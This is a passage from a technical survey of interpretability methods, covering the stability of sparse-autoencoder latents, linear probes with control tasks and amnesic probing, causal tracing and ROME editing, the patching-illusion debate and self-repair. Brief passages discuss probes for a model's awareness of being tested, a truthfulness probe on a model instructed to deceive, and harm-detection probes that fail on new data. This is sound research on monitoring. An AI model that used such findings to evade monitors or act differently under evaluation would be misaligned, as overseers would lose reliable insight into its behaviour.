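Two latents matched if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. The average match rate was about 0.75, much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, but they used a different model and also required the encoder weights to match. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

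The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still affected both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of them, against 11% for stable latents.

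The directions of individual unstable latents changed from one SAE to the next, but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same, so they were not simply noise. A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. The team created 80 features with unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, plus 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs reliably recovered the 80, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many other sets of directions in the plane can describe the same points about as well as the original 20, so each SAE learned a different set.

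This is evidence for larger units, because the subspace recurs even though the individual latents don't. However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 covered a region with roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole residual stream. That is far more than a single plane has, and the result doesn't divide the region into interpretable parts. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their synthetic model may not explain every unstable latent.

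They also ran the randomised-network check. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Stability therefore detects a difference between trained and untrained networks that description scores can miss. This is the best evidence here that many latents reflect something the network learned, but it is not quite conclusive, because SAEs on a random network may also find real information about individual tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents can't give each one its own latent, and different runs might end up with latents for different tokens.

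Instability also depends on the SAE's design. Ordinary ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting latents from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE initialised with them. The new SAE was more stable and almost as accurate. This result supports the reply that better methods can fix some of the problems, though the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

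Two latents can point in similar directions and still do different things, for instance if they fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing them. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a latent from one SAE, then separately removed its partner from another, and measured how closely the second change in the network's output reproduced the first:

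error = (squared size of the difference between the changes) / (squared size of the first change)

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half the size would just pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners. The result for random directions was almost inevitable, since they rarely point close to a learned one, but it confirms that the test isn't lenient.

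For the effect at the layer where the removal takes place, the error has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the latents fire across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Suppose two latents fire identically, so that ρ and r are both 1, but c is only 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. The error is then 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. Applying this limit to the formula correctly predicted the result of the test on the final output for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. Many latents that other studies count as shared would probably not be interchangeable.

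### Whether more data helps

Some of the disagreement between SAEs could come from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs in Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

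Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier. An SAE can thus preserve a model's predictions nearly as well as the reference does while sharing fewer than a third of its latents. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility separately whenever a study makes claims about individual latents.

The overlap may even be higher than it would be between independent SAEs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

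More training data may never make separately trained SAEs agree completely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions, including that the best solution is unique. If several dictionaries achieve the same loss, as might happen when features are crowded into a plane, no amount of data will determine which one an SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

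### Stitching dictionaries together

Even a latent that reappears in every run might be a mixture of simpler features or a fragment of a broader feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

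Bricken and colleagues had already seen latents split in larger SAEs. A latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If larger SAEs only split existing latents, smaller ones would capture everything the larger ones do, but in less detail.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents from a larger SAE capture information that a smaller one misses. They used a method they call stitching, in which they add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is new; if it rises, the latent repeats something the smaller SAE already had. For example, suppose an activation has a component of length 3 along some direction. If the smaller SAE misses it, the squared error from that component is 9, and adding the right latent reduces it to 0. If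 the smaller SAE already represents it, adding a duplicate doubles the reconstructed component to 6 and raises the error from 0 to 9.

They found both kinds in SAEs trained on GPT-2. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE half that size had nothing similar. Small SAEs therefore miss some features. But the test measures only reconstruction, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the new latents.

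Some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of the smaller SAE's latents. The sparsity penalty encourages SAEs to learn such combinations. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and both are present with a strength of 1, the penalty for using two latents is 2λ. A single latent for "blue square", pointing midway between them, needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. An SAE with room for nine latents can therefore lower its loss by learning all nine combinations, even if the network only represents colour and shape separately.

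Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented 49,152 directions using 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

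This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic as directions, but it is less clear what that implies about the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-4o-mini could identify a latent from its meta-latents' descriptions 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but the four wrong answers were random latents, so descriptions as broad as "science" and "Germany" would be enough to choose Einstein over rugby. The meta-SAE is also an SAE with a sparsity constraint, so it needs the same random baselines as any other. And a network could well use a single direction for Einstein that happens to overlap with its directions for science and Germany.

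Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task, since an SAE can be useful without being canonical. This advice is reasonable for building a classifier but less helpful for finding out whether a model represents Einstein as one thing or six, because the answer will depend on the dictionary size.

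### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can also stop a latent with an otherwise clear meaning from firing on some inputs that fit it. Chanin and others described this problem, called feature absorption, in 2024. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both should fire on "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the specific latent's direction can include the "starts with L" component as well. The general latent then does not fire on "lion", which lowers the penalty, as in the blue square example.

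Someone who reads the general latent's top examples would describe it as "starts with L" and would not see the exception. The activation still contains the first-letter information, and the network may use it for "lion" exactly as it does for "lamp", in which case the exception comes entirely from the autoencoder.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason that different SAEs learn different features. Paulo and Belrose note that longer training tends to make absorption worse, yet it made their SAEs more alike. Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than the reference SAE.

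Changing the SAE's design is more promising. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations by itself, so a specific latent outside it can't cover the exceptions to a general latent inside it. Matryoshka SAEs still miss features, though. On the synthetic data with rare and common features, they recovered somewhat more of the moderately common ones than the other designs did, but missed some of the most common.

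## Whether information that can be read out is used

A linear probe can predict a property accurately even if its direction is not a functional unit for that property. The probe may have learned to compute the property from other information in the activations, or the property may be present in the activations without any later part of the network using it.

### Control tasks

If a probe labels words by part of speech with 97% accuracy, the activations may represent parts of speech. But they also identify the word, so a flexible probe could instead memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed label from a set of 45, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels,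 so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the figures were:

- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- MLP probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP probe is slightly more accurate, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

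Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes for part of speech are most accurate on ELMo's first layer, and on its second layer they barely beat probes on an untrained layer. The second layer has the highest selectivity, however. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes on that layer rely on it more. Neither measure shows which layer ELMo relies on for parts of speech.

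The probe was the same in all three rows, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective on the paper's other tests. It questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how much information is needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which avoids tuning probes for selectivity.

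Control tasks are still in use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model when they are copied into another run. Earlier activations help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

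### Information that the task doesn't require

A selective probe can still find information that doesn't help the network do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network find the right answer.

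They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors, accuracy fell to 61–64%, but it still depended little on whether tense had varied in the training data.

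In a synthetic version, a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less reliably in smaller networks. Perhaps training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information it doesn't need.

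Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding about the brain. Researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorised the object.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by removing it. Their method repeats a projection:

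1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations h. For a property with two values, this gives a direction w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation: h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the results and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new classifier is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
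5. Run the rest of the network on what remains and measure the damage.

For a property with more than two values, each classifier has one direction per value, and each round removes all of them.

A single round of projection may not be enough because a network can store a property more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example h = (y, y), where y is the property. If the first classifier uses only the first coordinate, the projection leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can still read y perfectly. A second round leaves (0, 0).

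Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final layer and measured how well BERT then predicted words. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
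| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes of BERT detected the starts and ends of phrases about 25 percentage points better than guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

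Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage (0.085, p = 0.87). With only six data points, even a fairly strong correlation could go undetected, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a property can be readable but unused.

Even that result applies only to one layer and one task. In that experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers.

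The method leaves behind any information that a linear classifier cannot find, and it may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for the second problem by giving the correct labels back to the network and retraining its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but not for grammatical relations, so in that case the method had removed other information as well.

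### Removing a direction or removing the information

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction. Jiang tested this shortcut on small sequence models, including on a task that involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the removal, a new probe on the same layer matched the original probe's accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In the bracket task, a transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy even though a probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly.

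The effect of such a removal on performance therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the property. When Jiang used the repeated projection instead, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Some representations that had seemed unused turned out to be responsible for most of the models' performance on the task.

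Removing one direction tests whether the model depends on that direction, which matters if someone has proposed it as a unit. Removing directions repeatedly until the information can no longer be read out linearly tests whether the model depends on any linearly readable form of it, which may be spread across many directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 directions from BERT before a linear classifier could no longer distinguish 12 parts of speech, so their result is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information but no evidence that it has a single direction for each part of speech.

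### Probe directions in large language models

A probe can choose a direction that has no effect even when the model has a usable one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years, using prompts that end "was born in 19". They swapped the value along a candidate direction v between two people:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

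If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, and the model reads the birth year from v, its predicted next digit should move from 2 towards 8. The researchers measured the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's birth decade.

The direction from an ordinary least-squares probe gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no swap. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a direction with an error of 7.1. A direction trained to make the swap work gave an error of 6.4. It was 26 degrees from the ridge direction and 85 degrees from the ordinary least-squares direction.

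The reason is in the formula for the weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe gives each direction the weight

weight = c / (s + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the birth year, s is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0.

Suppose one direction carries real information, with covariance c = 0.5 and variance s = 1, and another barely varies, with c = 0.0001 and s = 0.0001. The second direction's covariance could easily be sampling noise, but ordinary regression gives that direction a weight of 1 and the informative one only 0.5. With λ/n = 1, the low-variance direction's weight falls to about 0.0001 and the informative one's to 0.25, so the combined direction points almost entirely along the informative one.

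In Llama, testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe predicted their birth years less accurately than the ridge probe did. But in a toy transformer, the ordinary probe was more accurate on new data and still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues also used the swaps to choose λ, so their result doesn't show that ridge regression finds a useful direction without them. Even the best direction only roughly halved the error.

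In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

In five repeats, removing the latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer for 10.5% of statements. Removing the same number of latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 5.9%, and removing random latents changed it for 1.0%. With larger sets, removing the shared latents changed the answer for up to 27% of statements.

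The researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer, so some of their advantage is expected. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each latent was, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. When the team took activity into account, the share of changed answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which latents matter, but the probe is still relevant to the model's behaviour.

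The gap between what can be read out and what is used also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models scored relatively well on both decoding accuracy and causal effect. In Qwen3 14B, information could often be decoded reasonably well from the directions, but they had little effect on the words the model predicted.

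### Probes that track something else

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). The probes were 100% accurate, but each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the dataset.

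Steering the model along the supposed reasoning directions did not work significantly better than steering it along random ones. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). The researchers also report that accuracy fell to chance once they removed information about format. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that information included the dataset's identity, which was identical to the reasoning label. The experiment shows that the original accuracy was uninformative, but it does not show that the model lacks representations of different kinds of reasoning.

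The wording of prompts can also determine what a direction tracks. Several groups have looked for a direction that represents a model's awareness of being tested. They subtracted the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six wordings of each kind of prompt and left the task text unchanged.

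A direction can recur almost perfectly on new examples and still be specific to the researcher's phrasing. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. The wording also affected whether larger models seemed more or less aware of tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when Noël changed only the ordinary prompt.

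### What a probe can establish alone

Probing is well justified when the claim is only that information is available. If a probe beats suitable controls on new data, the activations contain information that predicts the property. This is useful to know, since a network can't use information it doesn't have. Using a linear probe also limits how much of the result can come from the probe itself, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

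Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it less when it can combine many activations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through random nonlinear functions. A linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly from about 100 of the resulting features, as it could from a trained network.

When used to predict the activations, instead of being predicted from them, the variables explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in a random network. This test shows whether a property dominates the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens, directions that accounted for a small share of the variance had most of the effect on the model's answers.

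Correlation may be enough for monitoring. A developer who wants to flag harmful requests can use a direction that the model itself doesn't use, as long as it still predicts harm when the requests change. Probes often fail to meet this condition. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful inputs were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new kinds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

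Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe for refusal. If it works, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Accuracy doesn't single out one direction either. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes and differences between averages gave different directions that classified a medical model's errors about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%. A linear probe could also read Claude's character count accurately, even though the count lies on a curve.

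A probe can therefore suggest that a direction is a functional unit but can't confirm it. Probes are better at ruling directions out. If a well-trained linear probe with plenty of data does no better than guessing, the property has no usable linear direction in those activations, although the network may still encode it nonlinearly.

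## Whether an intervention shows where a function sits

Ablation and patching test whether a component affects a network's output, which a probe can't do. An effect doesn't always mean that the function sits in that component, though researchers often conclude that it does. Changing one component may override work that the network does elsewhere, or activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Ablating an important component may also have little effect on the output, because others compensate for it.

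### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" less likely.
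3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one stored activation, at one layer and one token.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

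Restoring an activation may have an effect only because a later MLP layer uses it. Meng and colleagues tested this by repeating the restorations with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

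They tested this conclusion by editing weights with a method called ROME. It treats W, the matrix that turns an MLP layer's neuron activations into its output, as a memory that returns a stored vector when it receives a key. The key k is the average pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name. The team searched for an output v* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then changed the matrix:

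W′ = W + abᵀ, where W′k = v*

Many vectors a and b meet this condition, and ROME picks the pair that disturbs other keys least. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. The team took this agreement with the tracing results as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

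The agreement held for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect by layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

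rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The team then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each variable explained:

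- the choice of layer: 94.7%
- the tracing effect: 1.6%
- both together: 94.8%

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because average rewrite scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for scores based on paraphrases, for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, for other editing methods, and for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect raised that share by at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, which is almost what causal tracing does.

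Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact as the model runs, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can best alter the model's output. These places can differ because a transformer's layers all add to the same stream. If layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the logit for "Seattle", an edit at layer 15 that adds 10 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, even if layer 15 stored nothing about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, which fits the success of edits in many layers. But if an edit can also succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, a successful edit isn't evidence that the layer stores it.

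A successful edit also does not always replace the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on changes such as moving Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome. The edits reliably changed the edited statement but scored much lower on symmetry and synonymy tests, which check whether related statements change too. The paper also found that the causal traces of many individual facts lack the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported.

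### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching a direction can mislocate a function even when the output changes exactly as predicted. Take a network with one input x, which is 1 or −1, and three hidden numbers:

h = (x, x, 0)

output = h₁ + 2h₃

The output always equals x. The network never reads h₂, and h₃ is 0 for both inputs. Suppose a researcher proposes that the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 carries x, and tests this by patching its value from the run with x = −1 into the run with x = 1:

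- value along v when x = 1: 1/√2
- value along v when x = −1: −1/√2
- change needed: −√2
- patched activation: (1, 1, 0) − √2 v = (1, 0, −1)
- output: 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

The output flips from 1 to −1 as if v carried the input, although x normally reaches the output only through h₁, which the patch left unchanged. The flip occurs because the patch transferred a difference in h₂, which has no effect on the output, to h₃, which does affect the output but is normally constant. Patching h₂ or h₃ alone leaves the output at 1.

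The example is Makelov, Lange and Nanda's toy network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), with the coordinates reordered. They call a direction like h₂ causally disconnected and one like h₃ dormant, and they found a similar combination in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and to later heads that use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

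Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the same effect on the output as swapping the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two logits are equal on average, and anything above 100% means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

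| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is large in an MLP layer because 3,072 neurons feed only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the residual stream. For the residual stream, the team defined the disconnected part as whatever the main name-copying heads don't read.

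In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output alone, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect without the corresponding part. The team also found a direction in the MLP with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt the original direction, since a layer with random weights can't have learned to track the order of names.

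The same mechanism may explain why facts can be edited in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is close to an intervention along a single direction of neuron activity. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, all rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the layer takes part.

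### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a direction the network really uses can fail the same test. In the toy network, the output depends on h only through h₁ + 2h₃, so only the component of a direction along (1, 0, 2) can affect it. For h₁'s own direction, (1, 0, 0), that component is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with it moves the output from 1 to 0.6 instead of to −1, so the direction that carries x keeps only 20% of its effect. The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction.

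This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the component to length 1, and both directions then keep their full effect because both components point along (1, 0, 2). Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling but think it makes the problem worse. The test still fails to tell the two directions apart, but only because the toy network has a single output. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so two directions can have quite different connected parts.

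The broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Real inputs produce activations that vary in many directions, including some that later components ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part too, as will many ordinary patches. Wu and colleagues see no reason to call these effects illusions and regard them as facts about distributed representations.

They also doubt that the MLP direction was a success. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and the logit measure can make a negligible change look large. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may send the same signal, so no single one can change the answer alone.

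Makelov and colleagues concede that their argument depends on an assumption about units. If we rotate the toy network's hidden coordinates, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become the disconnected and dormant directions. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they reject because attention heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. They also admit that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the names' order and normally cancel each other out, but consider this unlikely.

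The disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". The MLP patch shows that the layer could carry the signal under an intervention, but a claim about where the function sits is about what the layer does without one. Patching the whole layer has almost no effect, which favours Makelov and colleagues on that question unless two large contributions cancel out.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments on this task suggest that even the attention heads are too small a unit. Intervening on a direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in about 48% of cases. The rate was 0% for directions within any single head, and less than 20% for the two heads that earlier work had identified, taken together.

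### Self-repair

When a patch activates a dormant route, researchers may attribute a function to a component that doesn't perform it. Ablation can lead them to miss a function that a component does perform. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

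Researchers can measure this compensation because each attention head adds its output to the residual stream. They can calculate how much that output contributes directly to the right answer's logit, then compare this with how far the logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head contributes 2 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, changes in later components have made up the other 1.5. Judging the head by the fall alone would underestimate its normal contribution by three-quarters.

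*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, replacing each head's output with its output on other text. It averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest, so that they would reflect its actual role. The rest of the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but removing them still had a small, noticeable effect.

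A network can compensate for an ablated component without having a spare copy of it. In the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name are followed by two "negative heads", which lower the logits of names that the model is already inclined to predict. When researchers ablate the copying heads, the model is less inclined to predict the right name, so the negative heads lower that name's logit less than usual. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

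A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component has no role. Ablating several components together can reveal a backup, as it did for the six Llama neurons that handle "an". Measuring a component's direct contribution to the output also helps, but it misses the component's effects through later layers.

### The Lion King neurons

In a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. The riddle takes two steps, and the intermediate answer is Simba, the hero. When Cammarata removed 18 neurons that he had found in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when he removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

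The comparison with random neurons makes this a proper causal experiment, and the wrong answer is informative because the model seems to stop halfway through the reasoning. But the result doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons would work equally well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

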